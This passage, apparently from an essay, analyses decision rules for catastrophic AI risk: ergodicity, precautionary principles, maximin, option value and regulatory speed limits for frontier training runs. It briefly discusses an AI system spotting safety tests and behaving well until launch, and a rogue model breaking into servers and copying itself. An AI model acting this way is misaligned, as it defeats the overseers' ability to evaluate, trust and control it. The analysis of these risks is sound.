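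The argument that humanity has only one history still has some force. Three gamblers can share their winnings, but humanity knows of no other civilization that could cover its losses. Collins notes that a gene has copies in many bodies, so its ensemble average is an actual average over those copies. The ensemble average is also real for a charity that funds hundreds of independent projects, but not for a gamble that puts everyone at risk at once.

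Probabilities still matter even though we have only one history. A patient who needs heart surgery has only one life, but has good reason to prefer a surgeon who loses 2% of patients to one who loses 10%, whether or not other possible worlds exist.

How strongly the argument counts against gambling with humanity's future depends on whether the danger ever ends. If training runs continue forever and each carries a 1% risk of ruin, ruin is eventually certain. This is clear from the time perspective but easy to miss when evaluating one run at a time, because each further run may look worthwhile. Someone could still defend never stopping on the grounds that the years before the disaster would be good enough, but not as a way of securing humanity's long-term future.

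Now suppose that there are only three dangerous runs, each with a 5% risk, and that humanity is safe afterwards. About 86% of possible histories survive, and in those, happiness averaged over an endless future converges to its level after the danger has passed. In the other 14%, the average is zero. The time average differs between histories however long they run, so there is no longer a single one to maximize. To decide whether the three runs are worth the risk, we have to average across histories, weighted by their probabilities, which is what Peters wanted to avoid.

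Over an endless horizon, the time average also fails to distinguish high constant risks from low ones. Annual risks of 1% and one in a million both lead to ruin eventually, so both give a long-run average of zero. Yet humanity could expect to last about 100 years under the first and a million under the second. Ergodicity economics gives a good reason to ask developers how the danger will end or keep shrinking, but it does not determine how much risk they may take in the meantime.

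## Precautionary rules against ruin

Expected value, the Kelly formula and the time average all require an estimate of the chance of ruin, and nobody has a reliable one for AI. Precautionary principles are rules for acting without that estimate. They restrict an action that may cause grave harm before anyone has proved that it does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains their appeal partly by past mistakes such as asbestos. Regulators disregarded the danger to people's lungs because it hadn't been proved, and the proof came too late for many victims.

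### What the different versions demand

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference. It holds that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage to the environment, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread statement, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote in 1998, goes further by putting the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity and calling for an open, democratic process that also considers doing nothing. The UN's World Charter for Nature (1982) is stricter still. It holds that activities should not proceed where people do not fully understand the potential harm.

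| Version | What it demands | Applied to a frontier training run |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty is no excuse | Cost-effective measures, even without full proof of danger | Governments may not put off safety rules just because experts disagree |
| Burden of proof | Evidence of safety from whoever proposes the activity | The developer may start once it has shown that the run is safe |
| Prohibition | No activity whose possible harms people don't fully understand | No run until researchers understand the risks |

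*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that precaution is already a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate the risk of extinction from AI. The paper acknowledges that lawyers still debate the principle's exact scope. The principle's term "cost-effective" also gives a reluctant government plenty of room to avoid acting.

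The Rio version hardly departs from expected value. A safeguard that costs $1 million and would prevent a $10 million loss is worth buying if the risk is above 10%. If the loss would be $100 billion, it is worth buying at any risk above 0.001%. *Big bang, low bar* (2023) uses its title as a slogan for the idea that the greater the potential damage, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. The stronger versions depart from expected value because they can forbid an action whose benefits outweigh its risks on any reasonable estimate.

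### A strict rule for a few cases

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) argues that nobody should take an action with a suspected risk of severe harm to the public without scientific near-certainty that it is safe. The paper reserves this very strict version of the precautionary principle for harm that could spread through a whole system and end in irreversible ruin, such as human extinction. For local, recoverable harm, it recommends ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

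Local harm differs from ruin because it stays limited and other people can learn from it. One person's death crossing the road does not kill everyone else, and it may make them more careful. Statisticians call such risks thin-tailed, meaning that no single event dominates the total. No one day, for example, could account for 99% of a year's heart attacks. With a fat-tailed risk, one event can outweigh all the others combined, much as one billionaire can own more than the poorest two billion people. Connections between places make tails fatter because a failure in one place can spread to others, as it did among banks in 2008.

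By this test, small-scale nuclear power does not warrant the precautionary principle, because a meltdown does large but local damage and engineers have studied it extensively. Taleb and colleagues argue that genetically modified crops do warrant it, because they can spread uncontrollably and cross with wild plants.

Taleb and colleagues treat ruin as an infinite loss because it lasts forever, so any nonzero probability of it outweighs every finite benefit. Since every option carries some risk of ruin, the rule cannot rank them, the same problem that the logarithm of zero causes in Kelly's rule. Taleb and colleagues avoid this by treating some risks as practically zero, because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years. This is sensible, but it means that even their rule depends on a judgement about which probabilities are small enough to ignore.

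They also reject the excuse that a risk is tiny and will be taken only once, because anyone who accepts it has the same reason to accept the next one. They conclude that we must treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable". This is too strong, because with a risk of one in 10,000 per run and ten record-setting training runs a year, it would take almost 700 years for ruin to become more likely than not, and the risk might shrink in the meantime.

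The burden of proof falls on the proposer because evidence of ruin arrives too late to act on. Regulators can withdraw a drug after the first patients fall ill, but extinction would leave no one to correct the mistake. Success so far is also weak evidence of safety unless the record is very long, because a single disaster would be enough to refute the claim.

Taleb and colleagues add that doubts about scientific models are a reason for more caution. Suppose the possible results of an action are modeled as a bell curve, with ruin four standard deviations below the expected result. The modeled chance of ruin is then about 1 in 32,000. If the true curve is twice as wide, the chance is 1 in 44.

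### Whether frontier AI qualifies

The 2014 paper does not mention AI, but losing control of AI seems to fit its conditions well. A model that can break into servers and copy itself would be at least as hard to recall as a genetically modified plant. A company can also give the same model to a billion people within days, which resembles the monoculture that Taleb and colleagues fear in farming. More familiar harms from AI, such as faulty code and bad medical advice, do not meet the conditions unless they spread and become irreversible.

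Of the conditions for applying the rule to AI, the one in doubt is that ruin must be a real possibility. Taleb and colleagues want to settle this from theory, without calculating probabilities. Researchers can explain fairly clearly in theory how a rogue model might spread, but the path from there to extinction is an extrapolation that experts dispute.

Taleb and colleagues' test for applying the precautionary principle may also be too broad. They place genetically modified crops "squarely" under the principle without describing how the crops could wipe out humanity. A 2016 review by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no substantiated evidence that such crops were riskier to eat than conventional ones. Taleb and colleagues would answer that a lack of evidence for harm does not prove safety. That is true, but a rule that treats modified corn and superintelligence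 alike needs a better way to distinguish between them.

Defenders of AI often point to the problems it would solve, such as ageing. Taleb and colleagues dismiss a similar argument, that modified crops will prevent famine, as no different from urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. They say hunger has simpler remedies, such as better economic and agricultural policies. The argument is harder to dismiss for AI, because ageing has no known simpler remedy.

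### Choosing the least bad worst case

Maximin is a formal precautionary rule that selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of one option that yields 7 or 6, depending on circumstances, and another that yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first because 6 is better than 5, even if the second is 99% likely to yield 15.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* describes two possible reasons for focusing on bad outcomes. People may give bad outcomes extra weight even when they know the probabilities, as in Buchak's theory, or they may assume the worst because they can't assign sharp probabilities. The second reason is more natural in the case of AI.

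A related rule, minimax regret, picks the option with the smallest maximum shortfall from the best available alternative. Under Bostrom's figures, it conflicts with maximin. Launching superintelligence gives each person 1,400 years of life if it is safe and none if it is deadly, while never launching gives 40 years either way. Maximin rejects the launch because its worst outcome is zero years rather than 40. Minimax regret favors the launch because its maximum shortfall is 40 years, compared with 1,360 for never launching. If the future of humanity also counts, extinction produces the largest shortfall, and both rules reject the launch.

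The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would use maximin only under four conditions, as the encyclopedia explains:

- Nobody can reliably estimate the probabilities.
- The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options it rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The threats are realistic.

AI arguably meets all the conditions for using maximin except the one that people care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum. A person with a fatal disease, for example, cares a great deal about a possible cure. This condition is easier to satisfy for a pause of a few years than for a permanent ban, because a pause only delays most of the gains. Maximin must also guarantee an acceptable minimum, and a world without advanced AI could still suffer a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic.

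In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions make the choice too easy. If a precaution requires giving up little and reliably prevents a catastrophe, other decision rules will usually lead to the same choice, so easy cases are little help in deciding hard ones. AI is a hard case because both the possible gains and the possible losses are enormous.

The legal scholar Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, favours precautions against the worst case whenever catastrophe is possible. He gives three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, politicians put off measures with immediate costs and much later benefits, and some dangers have no known probabilities. The first two are reasons to apply expected value properly, and only the third calls for a different rule.

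Sunstein's later *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024) names AI as a possible case of unknown probabilities but warns against maximin where eliminating the worst case would be very costly or would rule out "miracles". A cure for most major diseases would surely be such a miracle.

### When the expected loss is infinite

The economist Martin Weitzman showed in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that maximizing expected utility can lead to precaution without any special rule about worst cases. His result, the "dismal theorem", depends on fat tails and on how quickly utility falls as people approach total poverty.

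A simplified example uses the utility function 7 − 1/*c* from Jones's model, where *c* is consumption relative to today's. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance that consumption falls to half its present level, a 0.25% chance that it falls to a quarter, a 0.125% chance that it falls to an eighth, and so on. The total chance of any fall is only 1%, but the expected loss is infinite. At each step 1/*c* doubles while the probability halves, so each of the infinitely many steps lowers expected utility by about 0.01.

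Weitzman also explained where fat tails might come from. Even if consumption growth follows a thin-tailed bell curve, people have to estimate the curve's width from limited data. Averaging over all the widths that fit the data gives a distribution with fatter tails. Under his assumptions, people should then be willing to give up an unlimited amount today to secure one more unit of consumption in the future.

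William Nordhaus, another economist, objected that the theorem holds only under special conditions, such as utility that falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. In the example above, if death counts as zero, as it does for Jones, and nothing is worse than death, utility cannot fall below zero. The expected loss then shrinks from infinity to 0.0275, less than 0.5% of today's utility of 6. Weitzman knew that a lower limit would make the answer finite, but stressed that the answer would then depend heavily on where the limit was.

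The theorem therefore adds little to the case against extinction, which is a loss of definite size with some probability. It is more relevant to permanent misery, which could get worse without any obvious limit.

### When every option is dangerous

Sunstein (2003) rejects strong versions of the precautionary principle in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* because they lead "in no directions at all". Every choice, including inaction, carries risks, so a rule against risky choices forbids all of them. For example, halting AI might leave humanity without a defence against the next pandemic, in which case a strong precautionary principle would forbid both developing AI and halting it.

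According to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, Sunstein suspects that loss aversion explains why people find the precautionary principle useful, even if it is empty. People hate losses more than they enjoy equal gains, so they focus on the harm a new technology might do and overlook the benefits they would miss. This may well apply to AI, but explaining why people fear something does not show that the fear is mistaken.

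Taleb and colleagues respond to the charge that their principle would cause paralysis. They argue that people look before crossing the road, and that the principle leaves everyone free to innovate in ways that can fail only locally. This reply addresses everyday risks, but not a choice between two options that could each end in ruin.

Steel's answer is more useful for such a choice. He treats every application of the principle as a combination of a harm, a standard of evidence and a precaution, each of which people can adjust. The precaution must be proportional to the threat, which requires consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also forbid it. Efficiency means choosing the less costly of the precautions that pass this test.

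The rule "ban anything that might conceivably cause extinction" would ban frontier AI, but enforcing a worldwide ban might conceivably start a nuclear war, so the rule would also prohibit enforcing the ban. A stricter standard of evidence could require a threat that many specialists consider realistic. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers in language technology thought AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Frontier AI could plausibly meet the stricter standard, while a treaty that limited training and relied on inspections would probably not pose a comparable threat. The treaty would then be consistent, and efficiency would favour any less burdensome measure that was also consistent.

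In many cases, Steel's requirements keep the precautionary principle from ruling out every option, but they give a lot of power to whoever sets the standard of evidence. If AI and its absence both posed realistic threats of extinction, people would still have to compare the probabilities.

### Tiny probabilities and the charge of incoherence

A precautionary rule that ignores probabilities is easy to exploit, because anyone can invent a story frightening enough to trigger it. The philosopher Hopster writes that all scholars of the precautionary principle seem to agree that only realistic threats justify precaution. Many of them also want to ignore risks below some threshold, but it is surprisingly difficult to combine this tolerance for small risks with a special concern for catastrophe.

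Martin Peterson argued in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006) that the principle cannot serve as a decision rule at all. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out the argument. Peterson assumes only that a precautionary person prefers the option that is sufficiently less likely to end in a fatal outcome, provided that the outcomes are equally bad and the risks are not negligible. He then proves that this contradicts three other conditions taken together:

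- People can rank all their options without going round in circles.
- They never prefer an option that turns out no better than another in any circumstances.
- A somewhat lower chance of a fatal outcome can exactly make up for worse odds among the non-fatal ones.

Boyer-Kassem rejects the last of these because calling an outcome fatal means that ordinary benefits can't compensate for it. He adds that the proof requires a list of all possible outcomes, while many writers consider the principle most important when nobody can make one. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, responds with broader proofs that do not require people to compare every likelihood or value. One rule he targets treats two options as equally acceptable whenever they carry the same risk of catastrophe. This is easy to fix by choosing the option with the greater benefits when the risks are equal.

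The repaired rule always prefers the option with lower risk, so it is coherent but would sacrifice any benefit for the slightest gain in safety. Most defenders of precaution want to allow some trade-offs, and Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, shows what they must give up to do so.

One approach is to ignore small differences in risk. Suppose a society ignores differences of 0.1 percentage points but refuses to add a full percentage point of risk, whatever the benefit. If each of ten training runs adds 0.1 points and brings a large benefit, the society prefers one run to none, two to one, and so on up to ten. But it also prefers none to ten, because ten runs add a full point. Its preferences are circular, like those of someone who takes all the devil's tickets and then wants the original back.

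The other approach is to ignore any risk below a threshold. If the threshold is 1% and each of ten runs carries a 0.2% risk, every run is acceptable on its own, but together they carry a risk of about 2%. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh raises this problem for AI in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*. A government will probably permit each system if it considers them one at a time, but call for caution if it considers the whole series, and the principle does not specify which way to assess them. She expects politicians to take the short-term view, as they have with climate change.

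Stefánsson finds that a threshold forces planners to evaluate all the policies they will ever consider together, which is impossible. But a rough version seems feasible for frontier AI. Governments could set a risk budget for all training runs over the next ten years and deduct each run's estimated risk from it. This would prevent ten acceptable risks from adding up to an unacceptable one, but it would again require estimating probabilities.

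### What near-certainty would require

A developer who had to show near-certain safety could not rely on past success. Even 300 record-setting training runs without ruin would only just establish, at the usual 95% confidence level, that the risk per run was below 1%. That estimate also assumes that the next model resembles the earlier ones, although the purpose of the run is to make it more capable. Survivors would also see a clean record even if the risk had been high and they had been lucky.

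The developer would need to understand the model well enough to predict what it would do in situations where a mistake would be irreversible. It would also need safeguards that worked even if the prediction was wrong. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear power stations set similar requirements in numerical form. The developer would have to be very close to certain, because small risks add up over many runs.

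No developer can provide such evidence today. OpenAI did not foresee or prevent the attack on Hugging Face, which was much less serious than ruin. In practice, a strict burden of proof would therefore stop frontier training as a ban would, but developers could end the stop by producing the evidence. They could also build systems too limited to cause ruin, such as a model that only predicts the shapes of proteins. This fits Taleb and colleagues' recommendation to change an action until ruin is no longer possible.

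Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also want frontier development to stop, but their argument does not depend on precaution. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they predict that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They argue that training does not let developers choose what a system ends up wanting, and that a system far more capable than people would pursue its own aims at our expense, leaving no chance to try again. If ruin is nearly certain, maximizing expected value is enough to justify a halt. Even Bostrom's calculation for people alive today, which has a 97% risk threshold, favours never launching over launching now if the risk is 99%.

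Greater uncertainty about how AI will behave would therefore strengthen the precautionary argument for a halt and weaken Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, which rests on a confident prediction of doom. Proof that the risk was only 5% would defeat their argument, but Taleb and colleagues' rule would still forbid the run. Druzin and colleagues note that most of the experts who warn of extinction say it is impossible to dismiss, not that it is highly probable. These experts' warnings support precaution more than they support Yudkowsky and Soares.

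A rule against ruin and a belief that AI would almost certainly kill everyone justify different ways of enforcing a halt. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* magazine in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and to run some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. A rule against every possible catastrophe could not permit that, because nuclear war is also a catastrophe. Someone who is almost sure that AI would kill everyone can accept the risk, since a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. If the risk from AI is only 5%, the airstrikes could be more dangerous than letting the training continue.

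## Waiting to learn before an irreversible step

A strict burden of proof stops a project until somebody produces evidence of safety. A milder case for delay should appeal even to someone who simply maximizes expected value. If the evidence is on its way, it may be worth waiting for. Economists made this case in the 1970s for decisions about land. Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974) considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests, and Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) examined the same kind of choice. Waiting keeps both options open, because a city can still build the road next year but can't get an old forest back after clearing it.

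### What it is worth to keep a choice open

Suppose that a society can release a new technology now or in a year's time, and can never take it back. Releasing it now brings a benefit of 10 in the first year. After that, the technology is worth 100 if it is safe, which has a probability of 80%, and does 200 of damage if it is harmful. The expected value of releasing it now is

10 + 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 50.

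This is positive, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would approve the release. But if a year of research will reveal whether the technology is harmful, society can wait for the answer. It then gives up the first year's benefit of 10 and releases the technology only if it is safe, which is worth 0.8 × 100 = 80. Waiting is better by 30, even for someone who is not averse to risk.

If no research were under way, waiting would be worth only 40, because the society would face the same odds a year later. The difference between 80 and 40 is the option value of waiting, which Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value. Immediate release would be justified only if the first year's benefit exceeded 40, bringing the total expected value above 80 and not just above zero.

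Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. If *B* is the uncertain later value of the step, and not taking it is worth zero, the option value is

E[max(*B*, 0)] − max(E[*B*], 0),

where E stands for the expected value. It is never negative, because people who learn more can always make the choice they would have made anyway. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have left it out by replacing uncertain benefits with their averages.

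Waiting can be worthwhile even if the information is imperfect. If the research catches half of all harmful technologies, waiting is worth 80 − 0.1 × 200 = 60, compared with 50 for releasing the technology now. If it catches fewer than a quarter, releasing now is better. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher never treated irreversibility as ruling out a step. Irreversibility lowers the benefit of acting now, and people then weigh that benefit against the costs as usual. The prospect of learning favours holding back when a step is all-or-nothing, but not always when people can take it partway and its benefits are not proportional to its size.

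### When only building brings the information

Fisher and Hanemann distinguish information that arrives independently of a project from information that only the project can produce. Biologists can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants without felling the forest, but an oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil off the coast of California. When information can come only from development, the case for some development is stronger. How much stronger depends on how much people have to build before they learn anything, and a few exploratory wells may be enough to find out.

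People learn about AI both by waiting and by using it. With time, researchers can analyse incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in, study existing models and develop better tools for inspecting the next ones. But they can't observe how a more capable model behaves until someone trains it, and some of its effects on society will appear only when large numbers of people use it. Economists who assume that learning comes mainly from waiting reach very different conclusions from those who assume it comes from use.

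*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) assumes that information about the risk arrives with time alone. In the paper's model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, a discovery the paper calls a disaster. In its numerical example, the initial probability that a disaster is coming is 20%. If one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average, and about half of the sectors that have switched by then can't switch back. By Bayes' rule, each year without a disaster lowers the probability that one is still to come, which drops to 8% after 20 such years and 3% after 40.

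A sector should switch to the new technology once the extra output outweighs the expected loss from getting stuck with a harmful technology, so the sectors with the least potential for damage should switch first. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, this rule implies that no sector should switch for about 18 years. Half should have switched by year 35, and all soon after year 40.

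If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take longer, almost 60 years, for two reasons. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and faster growth makes the distant future so valuable that a short delay loses little by comparison, much as in Bostrom's 2003 argument about settling the galaxies.

These dates are not a forecast for AI. The long wait at the start comes partly from assuming that the two technologies begin equally good, which leaves the slower-growing version of the new one only 11% better than the old after 18 years. An AI that cured major diseases would be worth adopting much sooner. In the model, the disaster is also survivable and spares sectors that have not adopted the new technology. That reasonably describes disinformation or faulty software, but a loss of control would also endanger people who had never used AI.

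### Learning from use

Gans (2024) reaches a very different answer in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* by assuming instead that people discover a harm only by using AI, and that more use makes them more likely to discover it in time.

One version of his model has two equally important periods. Using AI fully for one period brings a benefit of 1, but if AI is harmful it also does 4 of damage. People who could learn nothing from using AI would use it only if the probability of harm was below 25%. If the first period shows them whether AI is harmful, and they can stop if it is, they should try it at any probability up to 40%. At 40%, they lose 0.6 on average in the first period (1 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.6), but a 60% chance of finding that AI is safe and gaining 1 in the second period offsets that loss.

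If they can't stop once they have started, the prospect of learning makes optimists more cautious and pessimists bolder. With a 20% probability of harm, the best initial level of use in this example is about two-thirds, whereas without learning it would be 100%. With a 28% probability it is about 43%, whereas without learning it would be zero. The first users act as an experiment, and everyone else can still stay out if it goes badly. Gans's general results are similar:

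| How people learn about harm | If they can stop using AI | If they can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Only from real use | Learning favours faster adoption | Optimists should slow down, and some pessimists should speed up |
| From laboratory research | Learning makes no difference to early adoption | Optimists should slow down, and pessimists should not change course |

Economic Policy's summary, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, says that Gans's case for learning through use reverses the precautionary argument. His case is good for the harms he has in mind, such as misinformation and disruption to schools, because a laboratory can't easily predict how millions of students and teachers will respond to a new tool. But learning from use works only if people survive the first serious failure. It can justify a broad trial of an AI tutor, but not a trial of a system that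 might escape human control the first time it fails.

### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. In its model, a company decides in each period how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale back down. Scaling up benefits society if the technology is good and harms it if the technology is bad. The company and a regulator both learn about the technology as time passes and as it grows, but the company may know more.

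The company is also more willing to take risks than society is, either because it receives a disproportionate share of the gains or because other people bear much of the harm. If the developer in the first example receives all the benefits but bears only a fifth of the damage, it expects 10 + 80 − 8 = 82 from releasing the technology now and 80 from waiting for the research. It would therefore release the technology now, although society would be better off by 30 if it waited.

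An adaptive speed limit is a cap on the level of the technology in each period. The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast it would scale up the technology if it ran the company itself with only its own information. The company may not exceed the cap, but it pays no tax or penalty for staying below it. The cap rises over time at a pace that depends on what the regulator learns. In the example, the cap would be zero for the first year, and the regulator would lift it in the second if the research found no harm.

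Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is that no other rule, including any system of taxes, gives society a better guaranteed result across everything the company might know and every degree of extra risk appetite it might have. The first of the proof's two parts sets an upper limit on what any rule can guarantee. The company might know nothing that the regulator doesn't, and in that case no rule can do better than the regulator could by running the company.

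The second part shows that the speed limit always achieves at least this much. A company that goes as fast as the limit allows does exactly what the regulator would have done. A company that goes slower, despite being more willing than society to take risks, must have seen bad news or think it worth waiting for more information. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that going slower is then at least as good for society as the regulator's own plan.

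The second theorem shows that, if the technology can take only a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule with this guarantee that is also time-consistent, meaning the regulator would never have reason to replace it halfway through. For instance, a rule that paid the company to move closer to the cap might offer the same guarantee at the outset, but the regulator could later do better by removing the payment, so that a company with bad news would stop earlier. Time consistency matters because a company that expects the rules to change may alter its behaviour now to influence the new ones.

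The guarantee is precautionary because the regulator prepares for the worst about what the company knows and wants, but it does not assume the worst about the technology. Maximin applied to the technology would keep the cap at zero as long as the bad case remained possible. Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator instead estimates how likely the bad case is and raises the cap when the evidence is reassuring. The drawback is that the regulator needs a probability of danger, which precautionary principles were meant to do without. If it greatly underestimates that probability, it will set the cap too high, and the theorem does not protect against this error.

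The theorems also apply only if a regulator can measure the level of the technology and reliably stop the company from exceeding the cap. They cover a single company with no rivals. The company must agree with society about which outcomes are better, so the theorems don't apply to a company that would profit from the harm itself. They still hold, with a different cap, if safety work can turn a bad technology into a good one while people wait.

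Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be and who should set it. In June 2026, the month before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, they wrote that a 2023 call for a pause looked premature in hindsight because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm.

### Letting tests decide the launch date

How well a cap that responds to evidence works depends on the quality of the evidence. Bostrom models one possible source, a series of imperfect safety tests on a finished system. The developers initially think the chance that an immediate launch would kill everyone is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, which averages to 50%. Safety work then lowers the risk, whatever it is. Each time the risk falls by another fifth, the developers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

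The developers update their estimate of the risk after each test and decide whether to launch or keep working. Leaving aside the effect of the safety work, a single pass lowers the average risk from 50% to about 20%, and a fail raises it to about 80%.

Bostrom compares this policy with the best fixed launch date. The policy does better because it leads to an early launch if the system keeps passing and a later one if it keeps failing. As with option value, the tests can't make careful developers worse off, because developers can ignore the results. The expected delay is usually no more than a year or two unless the system starts out very dangerous. The improvement over the best fixed date is small in percentage terms, which Bostrom attributes partly to his tests being infrequent and insensitive. At the pace of safety work in his earlier two-phase example, developers would run only about four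 tests in the first six years.

He notes that such tests are better at identifying terrible systems than at telling a 10% risk from a 20% risk. If a system is equally likely to have a 10% or a 90% risk, two passes in a row make it almost 99% certain that the risk is 10%. If the alternatives are 10% and 20%, and the risk stays constant, it takes 25 passes in a row to be 95% sure that the risk is 10%. A system with a 10% risk would pass 25 times in a row only about 7% of the time. This limitation is serious because, in the earlier timing example, the best moment to launch came when the risk was 6.7%, and tests like these could not confirm that the risk had fallen that far.

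The model also assumes that a dangerous system fails tests at a rate that matches its risk. A system that detected signs of a test might behave well until after the launch. Suppose a system with a 90% risk detects four out of five tests and passes all of those. It fails 18% of all tests, the same rate as a system with an 18% risk that detects none of them. Running more tests of the same kind would make the developers more confident in the wrong answer, so they would need evidence that doesn't depend on the system's behaviour, such as results from inspecting its internal workings.

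Waiting for information is also pointless if the danger gives no warning, for instance because it appears only above some level of capability. In the first example, giving up a benefit of 10 was worthwhile only if the research would identify at least a quarter of harmful technologies. If the first sign of harm is ruin, the research identifies none of them and the option value is zero. A delay could still be worthwhile, but only if people used the time to make the technology safer.

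## The acceptable risk of one training run

Suppose a developer is about to start a frontier training run that will make the future 5% more valuable if humanity survives it. That would be like two extra years for a person with 40 left to live. The maximum risk of ruin that this gain justifies ranges from almost one in 20 down to zero, depending on the decision rule.

If a successful training run would raise total value by 5%, someone who maximizes expected value goes ahead when (1 − *x*) × 1.05 is greater than 1, where *x* is the risk of ruin. This sets the limit at 4.8%. The limit is 0.21% under the logarithmic rule with a floor, which treats ruin as if one person in eight billion survived. A 1% risk budget shared equally by 20 runs allows each run 0.05%. The strict Kelly criterion rules out any chance of losing everything, and strict precaution requires near-certain safety.

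| Rule | Highest acceptable risk for one run | Chance of ruin over 20 such runs |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 4.8% | 62% |
| Logarithm with a floor | 0.21% | 4% |
| 1% budget shared by 20 runs | 0.05% | 1% |
| Strict Kelly or strict precaution | None | 0 |

The right-hand column is for independent runs that each carry the highest risk the rule allows. After 20 successful runs the future would be 2.65 times as valuable, and a 38% chance of that has the same expected value as stopping at the start. The series therefore has a higher expected value than stopping only if the runs are safer than the limit. If each run carried a 1% risk, the 20 runs would more than double the expected value of the future, with an 18% chance of ruin. Someone who followed the logarithmic rule or the budget would refuse every one of those runs.

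The 0.21% limit depends on the floor. If the value of being alive is 6, Jones's figure, instead of 22.8, the limit rises to 0.8% and the chance of ruin over 20 runs rises to 14%.

Larger benefits widen the gap between the rules. If each run made the future 50% more valuable, the expected-value limit would be 33%, which would make ruin within 20 runs practically certain. The logarithmic limit would start at 1.7%, with a 26% chance of ruin over the series. The budget and the strict rules would stay the same because they don't depend on the benefit.

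A 5% gain is also much harder to achieve on the impersonal view. If humanity could last another billion years, a run that only brought better technology a year sooner would add about a billionth to the value of the future, and maximizing expected value would justify a risk of only about one in a billion. To justify a 4.8% risk, the run would have to raise the expected value of that entire future by 5%, for instance by raising humanity's chance of surviving other dangers from 80% to 84%.

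The limits fall sharply if only the last run brings a benefit. Suppose the first 19 runs only make the 20th possible, and the 20th brings the 5%. The whole series may then carry only as much risk as one run did before. Expected value allows 4.8% in total, or 0.24% per run, and the logarithmic rule allows 0.21% in total, or about 0.01% per run. The 1% budget, which was stricter than the logarithmic rule in the table, is now looser.

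A regulator who judged each of these runs separately would be too strict with the first and too lenient with the last. They would reject the first run because it brings danger and no benefit, even if the series as a whole was worthwhile. By the 20th and last run, the earlier dangers have passed, so a 4.8% risk for that run alone would be acceptable on expected value. But if everyone knew from the start that the last run would be that dangerous, none of the earlier runs would be worth any risk.

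### When multiplying the risks misleads

Multiplying the survival chances of separate runs overstates the danger if a single unknown fact makes the runs all dangerous or all safe. One such fact is how hard it is to align an AI, that is, to get it to pursue the goals its makers intend.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that alignment is hard. If it is, every run carries a 10% risk of ruin, and if it isn't, no run carries any. The first run then has a risk of 10% × 10% = 1%. Fifty independent runs at 1% each would bring a 39% chance of ruin, but here the chance is

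10% × (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) = 9.9%.

However many runs follow, the total can never exceed 10%, the chance that alignment is hard.

The danger also comes early, with more than half of it in the first seven runs. A plan to stop after 20 or 30 would therefore prevent very little of it. Finding out beforehand whether alignment is hard would help much more. In the earlier example, someone who maximizes expected value would start the run at a 1% risk but refuse it if they knew the real risk was 10%.

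In this example, each run without ruin is evidence that alignment is not hard. After ten such runs, the chance that alignment is hard has fallen from 10% to 3.7%, and the risk of the next run from 1% to 0.37%. Someone who followed the logarithmic rule would refuse the first run but accept the 17th, even though reaching the 17th requires taking the first 16. The lower estimates also depend on the assumption that, if alignment is hard, weak and strong models are equally dangerous.

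If the risk grows with capability, multiplying an early run's estimated risk by the number of runs greatly underestimates the total. Ten runs with a constant risk of 0.1% each carry a 1% chance of ruin overall. If the risk starts at 0.1% and doubles with every run, the overall chance is 72%.

### Where a ceiling of 1% a month comes from

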